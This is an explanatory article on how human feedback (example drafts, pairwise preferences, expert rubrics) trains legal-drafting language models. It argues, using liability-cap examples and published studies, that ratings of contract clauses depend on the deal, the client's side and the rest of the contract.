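# Human feedback for legal-drafting models: why quality labels for contract provisions depend on the transaction they govern

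## How contracts are drafted and how human feedback trains a model

Lawyers divide business contracts into clauses, or provisions, each covering one matter, such as payment, termination or liability. Many now use language models to draft and revise these clauses. The companies that build the models train and test them partly on lawyers' judgments of what makes a good clause.

A liability cap is a common clause that limits how much one party has to pay the other if something goes wrong. Suppose a software company is to host a hospital's patient records for $200,000 a year, and the draft caps the company's total liability at the fees paid in the twelve months before a claim. The company's lawyer would rate this clause highly because the exposure is predictable and proportionate to what the company earns, and because the cap has no carve-outs, which are exceptions for particular types of loss.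 The hospital's lawyer would worry about a leak of patient records, which might cost several million dollars, of which the hospital could recover only $200,000. On a five-point scale, the first lawyer might give the clause a five and the second a one, and both would be right because they are judging it for different clients.

Each of these ratings is a label, a recorded expert judgment that developers use to train or test a model. It can be a score, a preference between two texts, or a pass or fail on some criterion. An isolated rating records only the clause and the number. It omits the deal context, which is the set of facts that bear on whether the clause is adequate: the side represented, the stakes, the parties' bargaining power, the stage of the negotiation, the governing law and the rest of the contract. A model trained on both labels would get a five and a one for the same sentence.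 What can and can't a drafting model learn from isolated ratings, and how much would it help to tie every label to a particular deal or client matter?

The answer affects much ordinary legal work. In Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), published in October, 86% of 300 in-house legal professionals in the United States said their teams used generative AI for legal work, up from 52% a year earlier. That figure covers all legal tasks. In Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), 49% of the legal professionals who used generative AI in late 2025 used it for drafting. Both companies sell AI tools to lawyers.

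### From instructions to signature

A transactional lawyer, who works on deals rather than lawsuits, begins with instructions from the client about what it is buying or selling, what worries it and how badly it wants the deal. A company that signs many similar contracts often also keeps a playbook, a set of written instructions on which terms to seek, accept or refuse. The software company's playbook might tell its lawyers to open with a liability cap of twelve months' fees, to go up to twenty-four if pressed, and never to accept unlimited liability for lost data. A deal brief is a written statement of the deal's context, prepared for whoever drafts or rates the clause. Human lawyers often work without one because they have heard the client explain the deal.

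Lawyers mostly tailor existing documents rather than start from a blank page, as Fernandez notes in *Contract Drafting Classes Should Introduce Law Students to Real World Practice*. The starting document is a precedent, an earlier contract or clause that the lawyer adapts for the new deal. According to The Lawyer's *The problem with contract drafting*, people copy the contract from the last similar transaction, change only what the new one requires, and trust the rest without checking it. The hospital's lawyer might pick up a precedent from a purchase of scheduling software, where a liability cap of one year's fees did no harm because the software held nothing sensitive. The lawyer has to make clerical changes to the names, dates and fee, but the skilled part of the adaptation is noticing that the cap came from a deal that didn't involve patient records.

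The draft then goes to the other side, whose lawyers send back a redline, a marked-up set of changes. *Artificial Incompetence?*, a student note on AI in contract drafting, describes its author's summer internship in data center procurement, which involved reading suppliers' redlines, identifying terms that were out of line with the market or bad for the company, and suggesting edits for the next "turn" of the document. Washington State Bar News' *The Straw That Stirs the Business Drink* (2021) recommends putting explanatory notes beside the changes so that the other party can follow the reasoning. Goldman, in *How to Review and Comment on a Contract*, warns that a poor procedural choice at this stage can lose the client privileges later in the negotiation and, in extreme cases, the deal.

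As the two sides exchange drafts, much of their argument is about what other people have signed. In *Precedent Terms*, Buccola and Hoffman interviewed arrangers, borrowers and investors in the market for leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already carry a lot of debt. They found that the parties reasoned from recent deals, or "what's market", and that whoever wanted to depart from those deals had to persuade the others. If hospital contracts work the same way, the hospital's lawyer is more likely to produce three recent health-data contracts with higher caps than to calculate the expected cost of a leak.

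Suppose the hospital and the software company eventually sign a contract that caps liability at twice the annual fees, with a carve-out for leaks of patient records, which have a separate limit of $3 million. The signed text omits most of what explains this compromise, including who asked for the carve-out, what the hospital gave in return, and whether it had a second supplier waiting. Someone who later uses the contract as a precedent sees the $3 million limit but cannot tell which side gave ground. A model trained on the signed contract lacks the same information.

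### Three routes from a lawyer's judgment to a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection of writing that includes contracts. Post-training then shapes how the model carries out tasks. Lawyers can contribute their judgment to post-training by writing example drafts, comparing drafts, or setting scoring criteria.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example drafts. A lawyer supplies a request, such as "draft a liability cap for a hospital buying hosted software", and a good clause in response. The training program adjusts the model's internal weights to make each word of the clause more probable, given the request and the preceding words. The model receives only the request and the finished clause, without the lawyer's reasons or discarded versions. In the standard procedure every word counts equally, so a $3 million figure that the lawyer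 spent an hour deciding on counts no more than a routine word such as "hereinafter".

Comparisons ask less of the lawyer, who reads two drafts written for the same request and records which is better. One such pairwise comparison consists of two texts and a choice. Developers collect thousands of them and fit a reward model, a second model that learns from labels to score outputs. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

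P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Here u(a) and u(b) are the scores of drafts a and b, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose draft a, which has a carve-out for leaked records, scores 2, and draft b, which has none, scores 1. Then e^2 is about 7.39 and e^1 about 2.72, so the probability that a lawyer prefers a is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73.

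To fit the reward model, the training program works backwards from the recorded choices, adjusting the model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. If lawyers had picked a over b in 90 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap between the two scores would be about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 90/10. The scores can reflect only the reward model's input. When the record omits information that influenced the lawyers' choices, called hidden context, u(a) becomes a blend of what lawyers with different deals in mind would have wanted.

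The lawyers take no part in the next stage. The drafting model writes clauses, the reward model scores them by estimating what lawyers would have chosen, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the drafting model towards text that scores well. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and uses the same formula to train the drafting model directly on the recorded comparisons.

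On the third route, the lawyer writes a rubric, a list of criteria, often with points. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a good public example, with 30 legal tasks from a collection that the legal AI company Harvey compiled. Each task has a prompt, any documents it needs, and a rubric that legal experts wrote and other experts reviewed. The criteria award points for structure, style and substance and deduct them for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material. One task is to revise an indemnification clause, a promise to cover another party's losses, to favor the client more.

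For the hospital's liability cap, a rubric might give four points for a carve-out for leaked patient records, three for a general cap of at least twice the annual fees, and one for making clear whether the cap applies to each claim or to all claims together. It might subtract three for a reference to a schedule that does not exist. An LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a human, checks the draft against the criteria one at a time. A draft with the carve-out and the clear wording, but with a low cap and a reference to a nonexistent schedule, would get 4 + 1 − 3 = 2 points out of a possible 8. That total is the reward, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

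The lawyer writes a rubric once per task, and the judge can then use it to score any number of drafts. This work is still expensive because the expert has to define quality in advance. Developers therefore also have models generate rubrics from reference answers, commonly assuming that these are about as informative as rubrics written by experts. Yang and colleagues regard that assumption as unproven in fields where the reference answers are themselves disputed, and contract drafting seems to be one of those fields. The reference answer for the hospital's contract, for example, depends on someone's judgment that twice the annual fees was enough for that hospital.

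Yang and colleagues describe preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for post-training in domains without verifiable rewards, where no program can determine whether an answer is right.

### Why a contract has no automatic check

A developer training a model to write software can run each program against a set of tests. For mathematics, a proof checker can accept or reject a formal proof. Both checks are quick and need no expert at the moment of scoring, so a developer can repeat them millions of times. Software can also catch some faults in a contract, such as an undefined capitalized term, a cross-reference to a missing clause, or an amount in words that differs from the amount in figures. The software company's original cap would pass all these tests but still leave the hospital several million dollars short after a leak.

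Waiting to see how a contract performs is a poor substitute for human feedback, because most contracts never come before a court. The parties do what they promised or settle in private. If the hospital's cap ever matters, it may be in the fourth year, and by then the result will depend on how many records leaked, what the supplier can afford to pay, which court hears the case and whether the hospital still needs the software. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about litigation briefs, where strong work can lose on bad facts and weak work can win because the law clearly favoured its side. The problem is worse for contracts because they often lack even the ruling that a brief gets. If nobody has litigated a cap, it may have been so clear that both sides settled at once, or no loss may ever have occurred.

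Even when courts do rule, their decisions have little effect on drafting. Chowdhury, Chudkowski and Gulati interviewed transactional lawyers for a 2025 article, and Adams on Contract Drafting's *Lawyers Pay Attention to Caselaw Unless They Don't* quotes their finding that the vast majority did not regularly read cases and update their contracts in response. These lawyers followed earlier forms, often because of pressure to stay consistent with past deals.

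Buccola and Hoffman think buyers do not reliably pay more for better versions of many terms, which would make price an unreliable check on quality. Their main example is a clause in loan agreements that protects the original lenders if the borrower later takes on more debt at a higher yield. If the new yield exceeds the old one by more than a set margin, typically 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point), the borrower must raise the old yield to match. Everyone in the market knows that a margin of 50 or 75 would leave the lenders more exposed, and the parties negotiate the number hard. But nobody can say even roughly what the change is worth, because its effect depends on too many possible futures, interacts with other terms, and is small compared with the ordinary noise in prices. The evidence comes from interviews in a single market, and Buccola and Hoffman accept that other terms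 do affect the price, but they see the same pattern in merger agreements and commercial leases.

The other side's signature is also weak evidence of a provision's quality. A software company that accepts the hospital's cap without comment may have thought it fair, needed the sale, or been willing to concede twice as much.

This leaves lawyers' judgment as the working standard and makes it hard to test. When Yang and colleagues compared preferences with rubrics, they had no independent measure of quality, since each method amounts to a definition of quality. They therefore used a language model to produce work at three deliberately different levels of quality for each task, then checked whether the lawyers' labels ranked the levels in the intended order.

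## Why a clause that suits one deal fails in another

When a lawyer judges a clause, the question is what it would do for the client if something went wrong, and the answer rests largely on facts outside the clause. Take an illustrative software contract that costs $120,000 a year and contains this liability cap:

"Supplier's total liability under this agreement will not exceed the fees paid in the twelve months before the claim."

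In deal 1, the software books meeting rooms. The worst plausible failure would cost the customer about $50,000 in wasted staff time, all of which it could recover under the cap. In deal 2, the software runs the payroll of a company with several thousand employees. A leak of bank details and tax numbers could cost that customer $4 million, and it could recover 3% of that under the cap. Its lawyer should refuse the clause, or at least ask for a separate, much higher limit for leaked data.

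Deal 3 is deal 2 with the supplier as the client. The supplier's insurance pays up to $2 million for a data leak. If the customer's lawyer got the cap removed, the supplier would have to pay $2 million of a $4 million claim itself. That is nearly seventeen years of fees from this customer and could ruin a small company. The supplier's lawyer therefore wants to keep the clause, even though the customer's lawyer should refuse it.

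A limit of $2 million might suit both the customer and the supplier. It would raise the customer's recovery from 3% of the loss to 50%, and the insurer would pay. The customer would also give up less than it seems to, because a bankrupt supplier can't pay the remaining $2 million. But a lawyer could propose this figure only after learning the limit of the supplier's insurance policy, which the clause doesn't mention.

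### The client's side, its possible losses and its leverage

Some wording favors the same side in every deal. When a company is sold, the seller makes a long list of statements about the business, called representations and warranties, and tries to soften the risky ones, as in "To Seller's knowledge, no major customer intends to leave." How much this sentence protects the buyer depends on how the contract defines "knowledge". According to Goulston & Storrs' *2025 ABA Private Target M&A Deal Points Study* (2026), the law firm's summary of the American Bar Association's latest survey of company sales, sellers want the word to cover only what they actually knew, while buyers want it to include what a reasonable inquiry would have turned up. The buyers' definition appeared in 90% of the 139 agreements surveyed, which date from 2024 and early 2025. A seller's lawyer who gives the narrow definition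 top marks is right about the client's interest, but the client will probably not get that definition.

The kind of loss matters as well as its size. Many software contracts deal with outages through a clause such as "Customer's only remedy for downtime is a credit of 5% of that month's fee." On a contract worth $120,000 a year, the credit is $500. That is tolerable when employees can't book meeting rooms for an afternoon. If the payroll system fails on payday, several thousand staff go unpaid and the employer may owe penalties for late wages, but it can't claim for these losses because the credit is its only remedy.

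Bargaining power affects what a lawyer can sensibly ask for. Suppose the payroll supplier offers to raise its cap to "three times the annual fees". The customer could then recover at most $360,000, or 9% of its possible loss. A customer with four other bidders should probably turn the offer down. If every other supplier has insisted on twelve months' fees and the new system has to run from January, the same clause is a good result, and holding out for $4 million could leave the customer with no supplier.

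### Governing law, type of party and market custom

The law that governs a contract can cancel wording both parties accepted. "Supplier is not liable for personal injury, however caused" might be enforceable between two businesses in some American states. The United Kingdom's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 bars a business from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, so much of the sentence has no effect under that law.

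Whether a clause works can also depend on the type of party signing it. "The parties will keep the terms of this agreement confidential" is routine between private companies, but a city government may be unable to keep that promise, because public-records laws often require it to release its contracts on request. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, had four small language models draft clauses for contracts with businesses, consumers and governments, and the faults differed by audience. In consumer contracts, where the models did worst, the clauses tended to put too much risk on the consumer through broad disclaimers or a company's right to change the terms on its own. In government contracts, the faults tended to involve matters such as public disclosure and government ownership rights.

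Market custom is harder to see from the text, and the best figures on it come from company sales. A seller usually promises to compensate the buyer if its statements about the business prove untrue, and the parties cap that compensation with a clause such as "Seller's liability for breach of its representations will not exceed 10% of the purchase price." Whether 10% is normal depends on whether the buyer has representation and warranty insurance, which pays the buyer when the seller's statements are untrue.

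SRS Acquiom's *2025 M&A Deal Terms Quick Reference* (2025) draws on sales for which the company provided services. For 2024, the median cap was 10% of the price where SRS Acquiom identified no insurance and 0.35% where it identified a policy. The averages were 14.6% and 2.9%. Some deals in the uninsured group may have had a policy that the agreement didn't mention, in which case the true gap is probably wider. Seyfarth's *2026 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* (2026) covers over 160 agreements signed in 2025 and the first half of 2026, 62% of them with insurance. Its medians are 10% without insurance and 0.3% with it. The sample clause therefore matches the median for an uninsured sale, but in an insured one it would expose the seller to more than thirty times Seyfarth's median.

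The newest SRS Acquiom study, which covers sales up to the end of 2025, shows the same pattern. Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026) gives the study's figures for indemnification escrows, the part of the price that the parties hold back to pay indemnification claims. The median escrow was 10% of the deal's value without insurance and 0.5% with it. Only 43% of the insured deals let the seller's statements outlast the closing. In the rest, the buyer generally has no later claim against the seller for an ordinary untrue statement, so the size of the cap hardly matters.

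Customary liability caps also differ between Canada and the United States. Mondaq's *On Better Terms* reports that 49% of the Canadian sales in a 2025 study had a general cap equal to the whole price, up from 24% in the 2018 study. In the American Bar Association's data, as tabulated by the law firm Whiteford, about 8% of caps were that high. The Canadian and American studies sample different deals, so the comparison is loose, but a cap of 10% of the price that looks ordinary to a lawyer in Chicago may strike a lawyer in Toronto as generous to the seller.

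Customary terms also change with bargaining power. Goulston & Storrs report that the average cap in the American Bar Association's studies rose from just over 6% of the price in 2021 to 16.79% in the 2025 edition, and presume that the market had become friendlier to buyers. Insurance was about as common in both periods, so it probably does not explain the rise. But the average describes a typical deal poorly. In Whiteford's table, a third of the caps are below 1% of the price, and another 14% are exactly 10%, the median. Only 5% fall between 15% and 25%, the band that contains the average. A model that learned to write the average cap would write a figure that few of these parties agreed to. Fasken warns that such studies "do not trump deal-specific circumstances".

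### How other clauses change the same cap

The same clause can have a different effect when the rest of the contract changes. Suppose the cap in the payroll contract is clause 9, and clause 8 contains an indemnity: "Supplier will indemnify Customer against all Losses from a leak of payroll data." A leak then costs the customer $4 million. Courts order it to pay $1 million to its employees, and it spends the other $3 million on investigators, notices and credit monitoring. The table shows roughly what the customer could recover under four versions of the contract, all with the same clause 9.

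| Wording elsewhere in the contract | Customer's recovery |
|---|---|
| "Losses" means any cost or liability. No other clause mentions the cap. | $120,000 |
| "Losses" means any cost or liability. Clause 8 adds: "Clause 9 does not limit this indemnity." | $4 million |
| "Losses" means sums that a court orders Customer to pay to others. Clause 8 adds: "Clause 9 does not limit this indemnity." | $1.12 million |
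| "Losses" means any cost or liability. Clause 8 adds: "Clause 9 does not limit this indemnity." A data schedule begins: "Notwithstanding clause 8, clause 9 limits all claims about payroll data." | $120,000 |

In the first version, the cap applies to the indemnity because a payment under clause 8 is part of the supplier's "total liability under this agreement". One added sentence exempts the indemnity from the cap. The narrower definition of "Losses" then limits the indemnity to the $1 million of court awards. The customer can still claim its other costs as ordinary damages, but the cap applies to these, so it can recover only another $120,000. In the last version, "notwithstanding" makes the schedule prevail over clause 8, so the customer loses its exemption. A rater who saw only clause 9 would have to give it the same score in every version.

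In a company sale, the seller often promises not to compete with the business it has just sold. The buyer wants that promise outside the indemnity cap because, if the seller's total exposure stops at $1 million and it could earn $3 million by opening a rival firm, it would profit from breaking the promise even after paying the full $1 million (Goulston & Storrs, 2024). The reach of the cap also depends on whether the buyer has any other remedy. In the American Bar Association's study, 89% of agreements made the indemnity the buyer's exclusive remedy, so a cap on the indemnity would limit nearly everything the buyer could recover. Of those agreements, 85% made an exception for fraud.

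Lawyers don't catch all of these connections. In *Modularity is not the Law*, Mitchell (2015) thinks they are already wary of obvious cases like governing-law provisions, but less prepared for boilerplate that affects other provisions without a cross-reference or defined term to show the link. Most people skip the sentence "This agreement is the parties' entire agreement", for instance. If the payroll supplier had promised by email to carry $2 million of insurance, and the lawyers left that promise out of the contract, the sentence could prevent the customer from enforcing the promise.

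### What a reader can infer from the rest of the contract

A rater who has the whole contract can trace these connections and may also be able to guess a good deal about the transaction behind it. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman measured how accurate such guesses are. They took three signed contracts from court files, hid a negotiated provision in each, and wrote a short dispute that the provision would settle. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four answers, so random guessing would score 25%.

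One contract was between a performer and a booking agency. In the dispute, the performer had to cancel a show after slipping and falling. The hidden provision entitled the agency to its commission even if the show did not take place, unless the agency's gross negligence was the cause. The other contracts covered a law firm's contingency fee (a share of whatever the client recovers) and a tea company's supply of plastic bottles.

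The 465 online participants representing the public picked the right answer 55% of the time, and the 77 law students did slightly better. The 48 lawyers and judges, who had a median of 18.5 years in practice, reached 59%, a lead over the public that was not statistically significant. Six leading language models, each run twenty times, averaged 88%, with scores from 70% to 100%. A follow-up question tested the limits of the hidden term, such as when the agency would lose its commission. The models got both questions right 54% of the time and the human readers about 26%.

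Lawyers did worse than the public on the bottle contract. Most of those who missed the answer assumed that the tea company had to pay only for bottles it had ordered in a signed purchase order. That arrangement is sensible and common, but this contract also made the tea company responsible for its forecasts. The models usually got this question right, but none of the 84 runs that did so passed the follow-up question on price. Nearly all of them chose the price listed at the front of the contract, although the hidden clause let the manufacturer charge current prices, or the cost of raw materials plus storage. A drafter with the same habit would get the price wrong even if it understood the general terms of the deal.

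Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two-thirds of the models' success to general expectations about what such contracts contain and one-third to the specific text. When they gave the models only each contract's title, accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. The loss was concentrated in the performer's contract, where accuracy fell almost to chance; on the other two, the models did as well without the text. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the contracts to favor the opposite party, the models scored 60%. Their answers shifted with the new wording, but not enough, and Arbel and Hoffman call them "excessively obstinate".

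A larger test with 119 recent commercial contracts gave a similar overall result, 87%, but results varied widely by type. The models recovered 98% of hidden terms in promissory notes, which are mostly standard forms, and 61% in indemnification provisions. The sample covered so many types of contract that some of these figures must rest on few examples. Splitting the results by convention is more informative. The models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal default, and 59.8% when it departed from the default. A model sorted the clauses, so Arbel and Hoffman treat the split as suggestive. All six models failed on a license that let its holder sublicense to anyone without asking the owner.

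These results strongly support showing raters the whole contract. A reader of the payroll agreement would learn what data the supplier holds, what the customer pays and which law applies, and could infer that twelve months' fees is a low limit. The agreement may also have an insurance clause that gives the $2 million figure. The method probably overstates somewhat how much a reader can infer, because a term that the parties actually wrote leaves traces elsewhere in the contract. For example, the performer's contract had a separate sentence saying that cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission.

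But predicting which term two parties agreed to is a different task from judging whether that term served one of them. In the performer's case, the correct prediction is that the agency receives its commission even though the show didn't happen. A lawyer for the performer might have called that a bad term and asked that the performer owe half the commission, or none after an injury. The experiment would count the lawyer's clause as an error. Like the hospital's signed contract, the performer's contract would not show what other terms the performer could have obtained.

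Predicting the most probable clause can mislead a drafter. If a model read the rest of the hospital lawyer's precedent, the scheduling-software contract, and filled in the most probable cap, it would again choose one year's fees, which matches the old deal but is a poor cap for the hospital.

### The case for standard wording

Many commercial lawyers would object that contracts are less bespoke than this suggests. They reuse wording on purpose, and reuse has value even when a custom clause might fit the deal better. *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)* (Kahan and Klausner, 1997) argues that a widely used term brings learning benefits, because earlier users have found its problems and lawyers already know how it works. Such a term also brings network benefits, which grow as more parties use it. In a passage that the contracts company Common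 Paper quotes, Kahan and Klausner point out that investors can spread the cost of understanding a common term over many investments, while an unusual term makes a security relatively costly to analyze.

Smith (2006), in *Modularity in Contracts*, compares boilerplate to the modules of a computer program, which programmers can build and replace separately because each connects to the rest of the program in only a few standard ways. Smith borrows a parable from the economist Herbert Simon about two watchmakers whose watches have a thousand parts. One has to start again whenever the telephone rings, while the other builds subassemblies of about ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. A lawyer who reuses a familiar clause in a new contract benefits in a similar way, since nobody has to think the clause through from the beginning. Courts help by giving boilerplate its standard meaning.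 But Smith acknowledges that a clause becomes portable partly by being less tailored to any particular deal.

Some clauses depend little on the transaction. "If a court finds any part of this agreement unenforceable, the rest remains in force" does much the same job in a room-booking contract, a payroll contract and the sale of a company. An experienced lawyer could rate it without a deal brief, and might reasonably mark down a more elegant version because the other side's lawyers would have to study it. A drafting model could learn something useful from such a rating.

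The argument is weaker for clauses with more at stake. In *The Architecture of Contract Innovation*, Jennejohn mapped how the parts of merger agreements connect and found that the agreements were integrated to a material extent, rather than purely modular. Long use also doesn't prove that a term is good. *The Strategy of Boilerplate* describes how sophisticated parties kept government bond clauses that required every bondholder to approve certain changes, although many people in the field regarded them as inefficient. Even a clause with standard wording may contain amounts that have to be set for each deal. Two suppliers can use the same well-tested sentence to limit their liability and still have to decide whether the limit should be $120,000 or $2 million.

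### Defects and deal choices

A lawyer can identify some faults without knowing the client's aims. Suppose someone adds a clause near the front of the payroll contract, which moves the indemnity from clause 8 to clause 9 and the cap from 9 to 10. The exception still reads "Clause 9 does not limit this indemnity", so it now refers to the indemnity itself instead of the cap. Neither a customer nor a supplier would deliberately draft it that way. The same goes for a duty to give notice that doesn't identify who must give it. A rater needs the rest of the contract to find the broken reference, but doesn't need to know about the deal. The seriousness of the mistake does depend on the deal. In the room-booking contract, the $50,000 loss fits under the cap anyway, while in the payroll contract the mistake puts $3.88 million in dispute.

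A lawyer can assess the amount of the cap, the carve-outs and the definition of "knowledge" only for a particular client. A scoring scheme can separate these judgments from those that apply across deals. Narayanan and Singh do this to some extent, with one score for whether a clause is coherent and consistent with the clauses around it and another for whether it fits the business, the party's role and the size of the transaction. A low coherence score would usually still be valid in the next deal, while a low fit score might not be.

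It isn't always clear whether a clause is defective or just favors one side. Narayanan and Singh describe one failure in which a clause caps liability at the fees paid, with no carve-outs for confidentiality, fraud or infringement of intellectual property. Leaving out fraud comes close to a defect, at least judging by company sales, where Seyfarth found fraud exceptions in 88% of uninsured deals and 95% of insured ones. But the payroll supplier's lawyer would try to leave out the carve-out for confidentiality.

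Vagueness and silence can be deliberate. Arbel and Hoffman note that parties write terms such as "reasonable efforts" when they can't agree on anything more precise. In company sales, buyers typically want a clause that lets them claim for a statement they knew was untrue before the closing, and sellers want one that forbids such claims. Goulston & Storrs report that 69% of agreements contain neither clause. They describe silence as the compromise, although it leans towards the buyer. A reviewer with a checklist would probably mark the clause as missing.

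## Collecting lawyers' ratings of single clauses

A lawyer who needs a liability cap usually looks for a good one to copy, so a search tool for lawyers has to distinguish good clauses from poor ones. Wang, Zubkov and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset, the Atticus Clause Retrieval Dataset (ACORD), to test such tools. It contains lawyers' scores for individual clauses on difficult subjects, such as liability caps, indemnities and most-favored-nation clauses, which promise a customer terms at least as good as anyone else's.

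### What an ACORD star measures

Lawyers first wrote 114 queries, each describing a clause that a drafter might want. The team took clauses from contracts that companies had filed with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and from terms published online. Two attorneys and a law student then scored how well a clause answered a query, from one star to five. If their scores were more than two stars apart, or they disagreed about whether the clause was relevant, the query and clause went to a panel. The final score was the average.

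Scores of three, four and five would therefore average four without going to the panel. The hospital's liability cap, with scores of five and one, would have gone to the panel, but the panel could not have resolved the disagreement by asking who the client was, because clauses in ACORD have no client.

The dataset has 126,659 pairs of a query and a clause. The raters individually scored only about 3,500 of these, or roughly 31 for each query. Most of the others presumably pair a query with a clause on a different subject, such as a request for a liability cap with a clause on governing law, and rejecting those doesn't require an attorney. Wang and colleagues report a disagreement rate of 21% among raters reading the same query and clause.

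The star rating measures how useful a clause would be as a precedent for the query, which lawyers can judge without knowing whether the clause is adequate for a particular deal. For example, the payroll supplier's cap limits liability to "the fees paid in the twelve months before the claim". A rater might give it five stars for a query about simple fee-based caps because the wording is short and clear and the amount is easy to change. The payroll customer's lawyer could agree with that rating and still replace the twelve months' fees with $2 million when reusing the sentence. A drafting model trained to reproduce five-star clauses would learn to keep the amount along with the wording, although the rater awarded the stars for the wording.

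Some ACORD queries supply a little deal context by specifying that the clause should favor the buyer or the seller. But under the scoring instructions, being "too one-sided" is a defect. For a seller-friendly clause, the rater therefore has to decide how far it can favor the seller before it stops being useful to the seller, which depends on bargaining power.

### Faults in the clause, the contract and the deal

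To show the weaknesses of machine drafting, Wang and colleagues include a liability cap that a language model wrote and attorneys annotated. Notes of this kind are more informative than stars, but some of them require much more information than others. Suppose a model drafted this cap for the payroll contract:

"Supplier's total liability for any claim will not exceed the fees paid in the prior twelve months or $100,000. This limit does not apply to Excluded Losses or to a breach of clause 12."

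The customer's attorney might make the following comments.

| Comment | What the attorney needs to know |
|---|---|
| It isn't clear whether the higher or the lower of the two amounts applies. | The clause |
| There could be one limit for each claim, or one for all claims together. | The clause |
| "Prior" could mean before the leak, the claim or the judgment. | The clause |
| Nothing defines "Excluded Losses". | The contract |
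| Clause 12 is about notices. The confidentiality clause is number 13. | The contract |
| The limit is too low for a leak of bank details. | The deal |
| There should be a carve-out for leaked data. | The deal |
| The cap protects only the supplier. | The clause, but the client's side determines whether this is a fault |

The supplier's attorney would probably want to fix the first five problems too, but would reject the last three comments.

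A star rating merges all of this into one number. Three stars might mean that the commercial terms were fine but the "or" was ambiguous, or that the drafting was perfect but the limit was too low. Training a model on the number alone gives it no information about which problem to correct. If the raters also recorded their comments, a developer could use the first five for any payroll contract with the same text, and the other three only for drafts for a similar customer.

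### Searching for good precedents

The most promising search systems that Wang and colleagues tested worked in two stages. One model picked out clauses whose meaning seemed close to the query, and a language model then scored each one against the query and ranked them. With the strongest systems, about 17% to 19% of the first five results were five-star clauses, and the best figure was 20%.

That result is less bad than it sounds. A clause's final rating is an average, so it needs almost unanimous top marks to earn five stars, and if the collection holds only two five-star clauses for a query, no system can score above 40% on that query. But a lawyer using one of these tools would still have had to read several weaker clauses to find an excellent one.

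Wang and colleagues tried longer versions of only two queries, with mixed results. A longer query could include details of the deal, but two queries are far too few to show whether a search tool could make good use of a deal brief.

These results date from 2025, and current models may do much better. A more recent test doesn't show whether they do, because it used a small model. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (Atri, 2026) tests a system meant to always give the same documents the same scores, so that a regulator could rerun it. On 57 test queries from ACORD, 37% of the system's first five results had at least four stars. Its ranking of those results scored between 0.38 and 0.42 on NDCG, a standard measure that gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. Atri acknowledges that this is below the state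 of the art.

Atri's work also shows how easily a label's meaning can change when someone reuses it. ACORD contains commercial contract clauses, and a high score means that a clause is a useful precedent. The paper describes it as a set of insurance clauses in which a high score means that a clause satisfies a rule. A clause capping a supplier's liability could be a five-star precedent and still breach a hospital's rule that no supplier may limit its liability for leaked records.

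Kimouche and Touila (2026), in *Cascading Circle Loss*, asked less of their experts, who only picked the clause that best answered each query. The collection came from the legal software company DiliTrust and had about 150,000 training examples, with clauses in six languages. Kimouche and Touila considered five-level scoring by people at that scale "neither feasible nor reliable", so three LLM judges scored the other clauses by comparing them with the expert's choice. The label for each of these clauses was the score that at least two judges agreed on.

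The judges considered whether a clause involved the same legal concept as the expert's choice and contained the same type of information, such as a date or an amount of money. By those criteria, a liability cap of $120,000 and one of $2 million match almost perfectly. Those criteria are reasonable for a search tool, since a lawyer can adapt either clause, but the labels can't help a model choose between the two amounts.

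Training raised the search model's NDCG for its first five results from 0.71 to about 0.95. These scores can't be compared with the ACORD figures because the clauses and labels are different. Kimouche and Touila haven't measured how often the three judge models' labels match those of experts, so the improvement mainly shows that the search model learned to match the judge models' labels.

The deal matters least when a label only identifies what a clause is about. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (2025) includes a test in which a search tool has to match clauses to the definitions of their types. The test covers 45 types, with two typical examples of each. One type is the set-off clause, which lets a party deduct what it is owed from what it owes, and that label is correct whoever the client is.

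### Models as raters

Narayanan and Singh also gave most of the scoring to models, but asked those models harder questions. They combined 22 types of clause, 34 ways a clause can fail and three kinds of deal, and had each of their four small models draft a clause for every combination. They report 8,956 scored clauses, but their breakdown by risk level totals 8,869. They call their scheme for classifying the prompts CLAUSE and their scoring rubric LENS-CRAFT.

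LENS-CRAFT has nine dimensions: legal soundness, clarity, completeness, fit with the scenario, regulatory compliance, allocation of risk, coherence with the rest of the contract, formal drafting quality, and robustness when the prompt varies. Each gets a severity score from 1, for a clause that is ready to use, to 5, for one that is highly dangerous or likely to end in litigation. The final result is the worst of the nine scores:

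R = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₉)

A clause with eight scores of 1 and a single 4 is therefore rated 4, whereas averaging would give it a reassuring 1.33. The rule suits a liability waiver that is well written but void, because good grammar does not make it enforceable.

| Risk level | Business deals | Consumer deals | Government deals | All clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: ready to use | 21.0% | 19.0% | 31.9% | 23.9% |
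| 2: generally safe | 17.8% | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.8% |
| 3: ambiguous or risk-prone | 39.2% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.3% |
| 4: problematic or potentially unenforceable | 22.0% | 27.2% | 19.3% | 22.9% |

Only seven clauses reached level 5. The results also varied a lot between models, with 42.6% of GPT-5.4 Nano's clauses at level 1, compared with 9.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's. All four models are small and meant for cheap, high-volume work, so the table is weak evidence of how well the best current models draft.

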